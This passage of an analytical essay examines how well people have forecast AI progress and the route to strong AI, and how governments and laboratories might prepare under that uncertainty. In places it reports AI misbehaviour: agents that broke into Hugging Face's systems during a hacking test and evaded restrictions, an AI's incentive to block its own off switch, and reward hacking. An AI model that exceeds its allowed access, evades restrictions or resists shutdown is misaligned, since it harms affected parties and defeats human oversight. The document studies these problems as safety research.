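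Comparisons between forecasting methods also rest on few sources. In Mullins's data, forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, and forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 16 percent of the time. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so the low score may reflect that study's odd questions. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, even though armies had used bazookas since 1942. The numerical forecasts came from three documents, whose success rates ranged from 20 to 68 percent.

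Muehlhauser adds that most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. He thinks more highly of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies, in which experts gave probabilities for clearly worded political questions. But most of the questions in Tetlock's later project resolved within six months. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results from forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

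These studies mostly scored whether a capability arrived and seldom how it worked, which is an even larger problem for predicting the route to strong AI. One of the exceptions in Kott and Perconti's list was a forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. Of the seven assessors who marked it, six gave it half a point and one gave it nothing.

### How often trends jump

Forecasts based on trends fail when progress suddenly jumps ahead of the trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for such jumps. It called a jump large if progress at the previous rate would have taken more than a century to match it. In 2020 the group's founder, Katja Grace, reported ten large and well-supported jumps and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the transatlantic telegraph of 1858, which cut the time for a short message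 from days to minutes, and the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive.

About a third of the trends the group examined had at least one large jump. The researchers chose many of these trends because they suspected a jump, so the rate for technologies in general is probably lower.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look rare in fast-moving fields. If performance improves by 1 percent a year, a sudden doubling equals 70 years of progress. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown fourfold a year, so a doubling there equals only six months of progress, and a 100-year jump would require an increase by a factor of about 10⁶⁰. AI could therefore seem to most people to change very abruptly without producing a large jump by this definition.

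AI Impacts also looked at AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and led much of the field to adopt deep learning. It found that the drop in error rates amounted to less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, though that rate was uncertain because the contest had run only twice before. A major change of method can evidently produce only a fairly modest improvement in measured performance.

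### Predicted dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and many people repeated this as proof that expertise was useless.

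The result about experts came from a spreadsheet error, which Grace pointed out in 2016 and Armstrong and Sotala agreed was a mistake. When AI Impacts cleaned up the data and sorted the predictions by profession, people working on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. This doesn't show which group knew more, since people who think general AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

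Other findings held up better. Forecasters' ages and predicted waiting times were almost completely uncorrelated, which gives no support to the popular idea that people predict strong AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Predictions from before and after 2000 gave similar waiting times, so the expected date moved back as the years passed. This is not necessarily a failure to learn, because a forecaster would be right to move the date back if strong AI, having not yet arrived, had the same chance of arriving each year.

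Nobody can calculate a fair success rate for predicted dates for strong AI yet. Strong AI has not arrived, so the only predictions anyone can score are those whose dates have passed, and all of them were wrong. Predictions in a collection made in 2012 will keep failing until strong AI arrives, however good the remaining ones are. Sarma and colleagues name this lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

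### What surveys of researchers measure

The survey that Yudkowsky cited, in which a change of wording moved the answer by 77 years, was the first of several AI Impacts surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The later ones again asked some researchers about every task and others about every occupation.

| Survey | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by |
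|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 2060 | about 2137 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Sarma and colleagues say the columns differ because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But respondents were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could do every job, so the two dates should be nearly the same, yet in 2023 they were still 69 years apart.

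Smaller changes of wording affect the answers too. The surveys asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent, and others for the chance within a given number of years. The answers of those asked for a chance implied later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences can move forecasts for the same definition by 10 to 15 years. The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is about as large, but it is still informative because AI Impacts kept the questions the same.

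The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, and a few of those answers can be checked. In 2016 the median researcher expected that by 2026 machines would be able to write high-school essays that would get good marks. ChatGPT could do this reasonably well by the end of 2022.

### When AI outran the forecasters

Specialist forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best score an AI model would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Their median forecast was about 13 percent, but Google's Minerva model scored 50 percent.

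In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for experts on AI and other global risks, and for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level results in July 2025. The institute later found that superforecasters had given AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching that level by 2025, and experts about 9 percent. Both groups had also underestimated progress on three benchmarks for language models.

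The experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions, but the four results came from the same few years of progress and are close to a single surprise. Anyone too cautious about language models in general would have missed all four. The questions were also about tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest.

Forecasts of practical use have often been too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of neural networks, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI now reads many kinds of scan well, but hospitals still want more radiologists. Several car makers promised fully self-driving cars by about 2021 and missed the date.

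Estimates for strong AI have mostly moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts fell from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. But the survey median for automating every occupation moved 27 years later between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3. Daniel Kokotajlo's median also moved later, from 2028 when he and his co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 to around 2030 by that November. Either kind of change may be a sensible response to news, so the direction alone doesn't show who is right.

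### Whether anyone foresaw the present route

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the few surveys that asked about the route to human-level machine intelligence. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people, including participants at conferences on general AI and on the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited AI authors. The 170 who replied could tick any number of research approaches that might contribute most to reaching it.

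| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods completely unknown today | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |

Today's leading AI models rely on neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware. More than a third of the experts ticked each of these, so the group had not overlooked any of them. But the average respondent ticked between four and five approaches, and the most popular one, cognitive science, has contributed little to these models. If respondents had chosen each approach independently, only about 5 percent would have ticked neural networks, datasets and hardware together (0.396 × 0.373 × 0.355). The real share was probably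 higher, because someone who believed in one of the three had reason to believe in the others.

Opinions also varied by group. Among respondents from the general-AI conferences, 46 percent ticked whole brain emulation, but none of the most-cited authors did. The survey can't be scored properly until human-level AI exists, and the one-third of respondents who ticked unknown methods could still be right.

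Some individuals forecast the route in more detail. In the late 1990s Hans Moravec expected robots to gain animal abilities in stages, with the processing power of a lizard, then a mouse, then a monkey, and to reach human level by about 2040. Instead, AI has learned to write essays and prove theorems while household robots still struggle with laundry. Moravec had noticed in 1988 that computers matched adults on reasoning tests more easily than they matched a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He concluded that researchers should begin with seeing and moving because those were harder. His observation was right, but the field made its fastest progress by leaving those skills until later.

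In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) expected large neural networks running on special hardware. He estimated that the brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and that a personal neural computer would match this in about 2012. The best home graphics cards in 2012 were thousands of times slower. He assumed such computers would improve fourfold every 18 months, or about 2.5-fold a year, but the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Over 20 years, that difference compounds to a factor of roughly 30,000.

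Kurzweil also said that speed and memory would not be enough. He thought engineers would scan parts of the brain, copy the pattern of connections in each region, and then let the networks learn. Networks that learn did become central, but their designs came from trial and error instead of brain scans. He also said that suitable algorithms already existed for some abilities, such as speech recognition, but needed faster computers. This was nearly right, since the networks that transformed speech recognition around 2012 relied on training methods from the 1980s.

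Kurzweil's wider record is disputed. He rated 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 essentially correct, while Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded several futurists, put his accuracy at 7 percent. They graded different sets of predictions, but a gap that large mostly shows how much loosely worded predictions leave to the grader's judgment.

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that superhuman AI would probably arrive within the first third of this century. He expected researchers to learn from neuroscience how the cortex is organised and how its connections change, then build a similar network and teach it like a child. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* described five paths to superintelligence, ranging from AI to better-organised groups of people, and did not single out neural networks trained on human text. Like Kurzweil, he correctly expected a network that learns, but so far its design has not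 come from neuroscience as they predicted.

A few people backed large neural networks early. Frank Rosenblatt promoted a simple version in 1958. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio worked on networks through the 1990s and 2000s, when most of the field preferred other methods. In a 2014 conference talk, Ilya Sutskever said that anyone who trained a very big network on a big enough dataset was guaranteed to succeed. In 2017, Sarah Constantin still expected strong AI to need another breakthrough as large as neural networks.

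We know these names because they were right about neural networks. Other approaches also had serious arguments behind them. In the 1980s the Japanese government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers for logical reasoning, and Douglas Lenat began a decades-long project to write down common sense as rules. As with Cayley's fixed-wing aircraft, somebody had described the successful design, but outsiders had no reliable way to identify it. The early backers of neural networks now disagree with each other. LeCun now thinks language models are the wrong path, and Sutskever thinks they generalise much too poorly, so their past success doesn't show which of them is right about the next step.

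### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. This is one explanation for why good judges miss the winning idea. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out backpropagation, the essential training method, by the 1980s, but ordinary processors did one calculation after another and were far too slow for large networks. Meanwhile, programming languages such as LISP made it convenient to work on systems of symbols and rules.

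Graphics processors changed this because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. Computing the colours of pixels and the outputs of units in a network both consist largely of multiplying matrices. Hooker describes a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a paper from the following year that did the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards made for video games.

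If Hooker is right, someone in 1990 could have understood neural networks perfectly and still failed to predict their success, because it depended on demand for video games 15 years later, which drove the development of graphics chips. Forecasters therefore have to predict hardware as well as ideas. In 2015, Chris Eliasmith expected brain-like computing to help drive progress, but that kind of hardware never got as much investment as graphics chips.

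The lottery also affects what researchers learn from failure. Hooker's example of a possible loser is the capsule network, which Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2017 to help a program track how the parts of an object fit together. Its calculations run poorly on today's chips, so when a capsule network does worse than a standard one, researchers can't easily tell whether the idea is bad or the chips just don't suit it.

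Chance probably matters less now than it did in 2012. Companies design AI chips around the matrix multiplication that transformers need, which makes transformers cheaper to run and rivals harder to test. Forecasters therefore have a reason to expect the present design to last for some years. This is weaker evidence that the design can reach strong AI, because a better one may need a chip that nobody has a commercial reason to build. Hooker's argument about hardware doesn't apply equally to every rival, though. LeCun's JEPA systems also use transformers and run well on the same processors, so if they fail, the hardware won't explain why.

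### Design, date or properties

The people who made detailed predictions can be compared on the design they expected, the date they gave and what they thought the machine would be like.

| Forecaster | Design | Date | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | a simple machine that learns: right in outline | good conversation by 2000: too early | its teacher won't know what goes on inside: right |
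| Moravec, 1988 and later | robots that climb from animal abilities: wrong so far | human-level machines by about 2040: still open | reasoning comes more easily than seeing and moving: right |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | learning networks copied from brain scans: half right | a home computer as fast as a brain by 2012: too early | human-level hardware is a personal machine: wrong so far |
| Bostrom, 1998 | a network that learns as the cortex does: half right | superhuman AI by about 2033: still open | none compared here |

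Predictions about properties were the most accurate, with two of three correct. Predictions about design came next, and were usually right about the general idea of learning but missed where the details would come from. Only Turing's and Kurzweil's dates have passed, and both were too early. This ranking is plausible because a forecaster can predict a property such as being hard to understand without knowing the design, since nearly any system that learns from large amounts of data will have it.

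But the ranking rests on nine judgements about four famous men, and choosing other people or other passages could easily reverse it. Moravec's remark about reasoning partly described computers he had already seen. The verdicts on design also all depend on the rise of neural networks since 2012, and that route has not yet reached strong AI. If a different design gets there first, those verdicts will have to change.

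## Whether to prepare before the route is known

Forecasters cannot reliably predict the route to strong AI, so governments and laboratories have to decide how to prepare without knowing it. Some writers want serious preparation to begin at once, because they expect no clear warning. Others would wait until the design is clearer, since early work may prove useless and early rules may do harm. Still others would let development continue and make society better at coping with whatever goes wrong.

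### The missing fire alarm

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky called the timing of strong AI nearly unpredictable and criticised people who planned to start safety work once strong AI was visibly close. He thought they were waiting for a sign that everyone would accept, and that no such sign would come before strong AI itself.

He relied on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. Some students were alone, some were in groups of three, and others sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke. If nobody reported the smoke within six minutes, the experimenters ended the trial.

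| Who was in the room | Trials in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% (18 of 24) |
| Three students | 38% (3 of 8) |
| One student and two actors | 10% (1 of 10) |

If students in groups had acted as they did alone, at least one of the three would have reported the smoke in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Those who stayed in their seats said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a truth gas. Each student had apparently seen that the others were calm and concluded that there was no danger.

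Yudkowsky pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, because most alarms are false. But an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected the signs of strong AI to be more like the smoke, always open to dispute. He imagined sceptics, shortly before the end, still objecting that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. Language models now converse sensibly and write mathematics manuscripts, and researchers still disagree about how close strong AI is.

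He also doubted that people who say "later" have a plan. If astronomers saw aliens who would land in thirty years, he argued, anyone who wanted to delay preparing should be able to produce a schedule of what to start and when. His suspicion came from donors to his own institute. Those who gave one year tended to give again, but those who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to a year later. He advised anyone who meant to work on safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could for present technology.

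People in groups don't always fail to act. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander intervened in about 90 percent of the conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument only a little, because a fight is much harder to mistake for something harmless than smoke is. A larger crowd can also be more likely to include someone who helps, even if each person in it is less willing to.

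A better objection is that the students hid their worry, while many AI researchers have voiced theirs. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore sincere, and an alarm that only made it acceptable to speak up would not end it.

### Whether 2026 supplied a sign

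The events of 2026 are the best test so far of Yudkowsky's claim. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after more incidents in which agents evaded restrictions, OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models.

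By then, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed with him. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

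These events served partly as an alarm, because the heads of rival companies could call for a slower pace without looking foolish, and companies accepted delays to valuable products. But the companies were reacting to what existing agents had done. A company could pause for that reason while believing strong AI was decades away, and the pauses did not lead to agreement about when it would arrive.

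They also did not produce agreement about what to do. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings partly because they have practised since childhood. AI companies had not practised a common response, so each decided for itself what to pause and for how long.

Still, the pauses count against the most pessimistic reading of Yudkowsky's argument, since companies acted on a danger without first agreeing that strong AI was near. That is encouraging only if dangerous systems cause smaller accidents before they cause one that nobody can recover from.

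### The case for waiting

People who work on safety before they know the design may solve the wrong problem. In 2017, one of Yudkowsky's examples of useful work was getting a reinforcement learner to identify a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, defined over parts of its model of the world. The most capable systems of the following years were language models, which contain no such function that anyone can simply read or edit. Other work from the period has been more useful. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the intended job. Developers now regularly face this problem when they train language models. A funder in 2017 would have had trouble telling which of these projects would matter more.

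Another reason to wait is that research tools are improving rapidly, as Yudkowsky himself stressed, so some safety research will take far less work in five years. This argument is stronger for experiments than for training experts or building institutions, which take years however good the tools are.

Premature rules may do more harm than wasted research because they stay in force, and some companies that have paid to comply with them will resist replacing them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The brain-like system that Steven Byrnes expects would need about 4,000 times fewer operations. If he is right, the threshold would direct regulators' attention to the wrong systems. Regulators can also designate smaller models, but they would first have to notice them.

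David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, people can control it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and control has become slow and expensive. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, so it could hardly have designed good rules for traffic jams or suburbs.

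Collingridge's dilemma is as much about the risks of waiting as the risks of acting early, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to wait. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct cheaply and quickly if they prove wrong. For AI, he would presumably have preferred a reporting rule that expires after three years to a permanent licence tied to one design, because an early mistake does less damage if the law makes it easy to undo.

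### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) also thought that nobody could foresee the results of AI, but concluded that society should go ahead with it. When printing began, nobody foresaw that it would help bring about the scientific revolution or feed the Wars of Religion. Cowen therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He thought that people who argue at length about the future become too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how a society could be destroyed than how it holds together.

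He expected readers to ask whether they should board a plane if nobody knew whether it could land, and he answered that they couldn't stay on the ground. Most Americans had lived through an unusual period of safety and slow technological change, which he expected to end whatever they decided about AI. If it was ending anyway, they could at least get the benefits of more intelligence. He also saw no prospect of international cooperation and feared that a delay would give China the lead. Although he opposed a halt, he didn't object to all preparation. He supported research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, and had funded some of it himself.

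Scott Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* in Astral Codex Ten, calls it a fallacy to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, we would know almost nothing about what it would do, and nobody would find that reassuring.

Alexander tried several ways of making Cowen's argument work. One could say that none of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed humanity, so AI probably won't either. But one could also say that each time evolution produced a more intelligent human species, the new species replaced the one before, which suggests the opposite. Choosing between these comparisons takes an argument, and Alexander thought Cowen had given none. One could instead list a hundred possible outcomes and give each a 1 percent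 chance, but then anyone could lower the estimated chance of extinction by adding more harmless outcomes to the list.

Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, whether low or high. Alexander was right that ignorance is no evidence of safety, but he made a similar mistake in saying that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50 percent chance. If we then learn that "greeblic" is one of three possible colours, a third seems more natural, although we still know nothing about bloxors. Alexander's own estimate of a 33 percent chance of extinction came from long thought about the particular case, as any such estimate must.

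Cowen was not consistently agnostic either, since he predicted that the good effects of AI would considerably outweigh the bad. If nobody can foresee the medium-term results of a radical technology, nobody can foresee its benefits. His remark about the plane is more persuasive. Halting AI would also have unforeseeable consequences, so uncertainty by itself doesn't favour a halt. But uncertainty gives no reason to refuse less drastic measures that let development continue.

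### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a way to prepare while AI development continues. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They oppose policies that mainly try to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. Such limits require control over every capable developer, and if one escapes them, society may have no other defence. The limits also concentrate AI in a few companies, so one failure can affect everybody.

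They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. To reduce email fraud, for example, a government could try to stop every AI model from writing deceptive messages, or it could improve the filters and bank checks that stop such messages from succeeding. The filters would still be useful against messages written by a person or by a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet.

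Michael Mazarr of RAND applies similar reasoning to relations between the United States and China in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues against a proposal for each country to threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects if they get too far ahead. He thinks neither country could destroy hundreds of sites without nuclear weapons, or know when the decisive moment had come. He wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other's progress closely and keep investing. Above all, he wants the United States to become harder to damage by dispersing its data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing essential services to keep running with some of their systems down.

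Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields. He bases this partly on a prediction about the route, that developers will need several designs beyond the transformer and that this variety will make progress more uneven. But one of those designs could still bring a sudden jump, as Byrnes expects, and dispersed data centres would do little about a system trained on a gaming processor. Mazarr has been right about smaller dangers so far. Early in 2026 he expected a long series of threatening incidents to begin, possibly within months, including some in which AI models caused harm without anyone's orders. The attack on Hugging Face came that July.

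*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War. Nuclear planners spoke of riding out an attack, which meant keeping enough forces safe to respond after an enemy struck first. A country that could do this had less reason to strike in a panic, and its enemy had less to gain by attacking. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win a race or slow progress. They present this as a way to avoid disaster on the path to AGI "regardless of the course it takes". But the proposal mainly concerns attacks by other states, and would help less against an AI that its own developers could not control.

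Resilience may also pay for itself. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents to become a normal consequence of using the technology and argues that a modest advantage in handling them could grow into a decisive one. For example, if AI adds 3 percent a year to the output of two countries, accidents might reduce that gain by 1 percentage point in one country and 0.5 in the other. If they start with equal output, the more resilient country will produce about 10 percent more than the other after 20 years ((1.025 ÷ 1.02)²⁰).

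All these proposals work best when harms are limited and frequent enough for people to learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is very attractive if AI spreads slowly. If the first accident could be fatal, society could not rely on recovering afterwards and would need its defences in place beforehand.

### A worked decision

A simple calculation shows how these disagreements affect the case for preparing now. Suppose that preparing takes 1 unit of resources, that strong AI would cause a loss of 50 units if nobody had prepared, and that preparation would avert a share e of that loss. People would gain nothing by starting now if they got enough warning to prepare just as well later with the same resources. Starting now therefore helps only if strong AI arrives without usable warning. If the chance of that is p, acting now saves 50 × e × p units on average, so it is worthwhile if p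 is greater than 1/(50e).

| Share of the loss averted (e) | Acting now pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 20% |

Uncertainty about the route affects the result through e, the share of the loss that a measure is expected to avert. Suppose a measure would avert 80 percent of the loss from a language model but only 10 percent from any other design. A planner who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that strong AI will be a language model might calculate e as 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, which gives a threshold of 3.8 percent.

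But she should consider only the cases in which strong AI arrives without warning. Language models improve in public, so that route is more likely to come with warning than a small project with a new design. If language models account for only 20 percent of arrivals without warning, e falls to 0.24 and the threshold rises to 8.3 percent. So a measure that suits the most likely route may protect poorly against strong AI that arrives without warning.

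Davidson's formula gave ten-year chances of arrival of 2.6, 5.0 or 11 percent, depending on what counts as research effort. If half of all arrivals came without usable warning, p would be 1.3, 2.5 or 5.5 percent. With e at 0.52, only the highest of these values exceeds the threshold for acting now, and with e at 0.24, none does. If a measure cost 0.2 instead of 1, the thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 1.7 percent. All three values of p exceed the first and two exceed the second, so even someone with modest expectations has reason to take cheap measures early. Davidson's figures may also be too low, since they don't take today's systems into account.

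The same method can show when waiting is better. Suppose strong AI has a 1 percent chance a year of arriving without warning over the next ten years, and e is 0.5 today but would be 0.8 if planners knew the design. Acting today gives a net gain of about 10% × 50 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. If planners wait a year and learn the design, the gain is 9% × 50 × 0.8 − 1 = 2.6. If they wait and learn nothing, it is 9% × 50 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.25. Waiting is better if the chance of learning the design within the year exceeds about 19 percent (0.25 ÷ 1.35).

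Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that the field will stay uncertain until very near the end should put that chance much lower. The calculation also assumes that preparation works immediately, but anything that needs new laws or trained staff takes time. And planners who wait a year and learn nothing will face much the same choice again, and may be just as tempted to wait.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumed loss of 50. If the loss were 5,000, even a measure with e at 0.1 would be worth taking at a 0.2 percent chance. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. The calculation also leaves out any harm a precaution might itself do, which would add to its cost.

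### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than plan around a single date. They recommend preparing for the early arrival of AGI the way military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Language models wrote most of the report's text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers found nonexistent references, outdated facts and overstated claims in the drafts, and each researcher then reviewed every citation. They saw no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis, but they still watched for blind spots that several models might share.

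The report considers the harm that could come from preparing too late or too early. If AGI came in the early 2030s and governments weren't ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it came in 2050, early spending on evaluation and technical staff would still have been useful. But badly designed rules could favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody could measure how many inventions were lost as a result.

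The right time to act depends on the measure. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to follow demonstrated abilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern even before anyone sells it. They would fund research and training continuously. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs are visibly disappearing, but governments have to start building the systems to deliver it earlier, because that takes years.

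They also recommend triggers, observable events that would make planners review their assumptions. One is an AI system that can complete software projects of several weeks by itself. Another is when AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. Elsewhere they warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these. This advice is consistent if a trigger starts a review and leaves the response open. But a review can easily end in another decision to wait, so planners should at least agree beforehand who will conduct it and what the reviewers could decide.

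Both triggers are hard to measure. A project of two working weeks takes 80 hours, but METR's present tasks can reliably measure only up to 16. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit in March 2026. At one doubling every four and a half months, models would reach 80 hours in early 2027, and they could pass the trigger before anyone could confirm it.

The closest published measure to the 50 percent trigger comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. The two percentages measure different things, so the 26 percent can't be read as progress toward the trigger. Anthropic's figure covers one company and counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, and the company used its own models to make the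 ratings. The RAND trigger covers AI research in general, and the report doesn't define "substantially automated".

A model could do most of the work on a project that a person leads, so Anthropic might score much higher on RAND's measure than on its own. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. The trigger would already have been met if only Anthropic's code counted, but code is only part of research, and other laboratories may have automated less.

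In the Federation of American Scientists' *AGI Global Risk* (2026), workshop participants also preferred to judge advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating much of research and development or working alone for long periods, and thought benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. Measures of what AI can do apply to any design, but they need frequent updates. The RAND report described the leading models as scoring well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, but by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting a score of 95 percent.

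Outsiders can't easily see how much of a laboratory's research is automated, so they depend on the laboratory's own figures. A laboratory that expected stricter rules above 50 percent would have a reason to report a low figure, while one looking for investors might report a high one. Sarma and colleagues therefore want laboratories to agree now on a standard measure of automation. They note that competition makes each laboratory reluctant to go first, and suggest that governments may have to arrange the agreement.

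## Which preparations depend on the route

Some preparations would help as much with an emulated brain as with a language model, while others would help with only one. A planner who can't predict the route has good reason to prefer measures that suit many designs. But these measures tend to be less precise, and some work that seemed to suit any design turned out to assume a particular kind of design.

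### Theory that assumes no design

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, chose to focus on theory. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) thought that most safety work could hardly begin without a working design, so in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* they looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face. They expected the answers to help whether such systems came in ten years or a hundred.

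Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal method of tracing every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and working backwards to the best move. No computer could trace them all, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts had to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equally clear account of ideal reasoning and action, so that people could later judge whether a practical system was a safe approximation to it.

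One of their problems concerns an off switch. Suppose an AI scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 if someone switches it off. It has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the switch. If its programmers raise the score for being off to 12, it has a reason to press the switch itself. A proposal called utility indifference sets the two scores equal, so the AI gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown. Soares and Fallenstein considered this only a partial solution. For example, an AI that scores the same whether or not anyone presses the switch has no reason to keep the switch working.

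They admitted that such early work might prove irrelevant, but thought it much riskier to have nothing ready. They also accepted that practice often comes before theory, as when the Wright brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, but argued that theory has to come first when a mistake could be catastrophic.

### Safety work on known methods

Paul Christiano, who later led work on the alignment of language models at OpenAI, took the opposite view in November 2016. He thought there was a reasonable chance, above 10 percent, that developers would build "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI that needs no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. If so, researchers already knew roughly what they had to make safe, and it made little sense to wait.

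Christiano thought researchers would lose little by not knowing the details of such a system. Suppose each possible design needed a completely different safety method, and the most likely design had a 50 percent chance of being built. Researchers who worked only on that design would have a 50 percent chance of doing useful work, so knowing the design in advance could at most double the value of their effort. In general, knowing the design multiplies that value by at most one divided by the probability of the most likely design. With ten equally likely designs, the value could increase tenfold, so the argument is strongest if there are few serious candidates.

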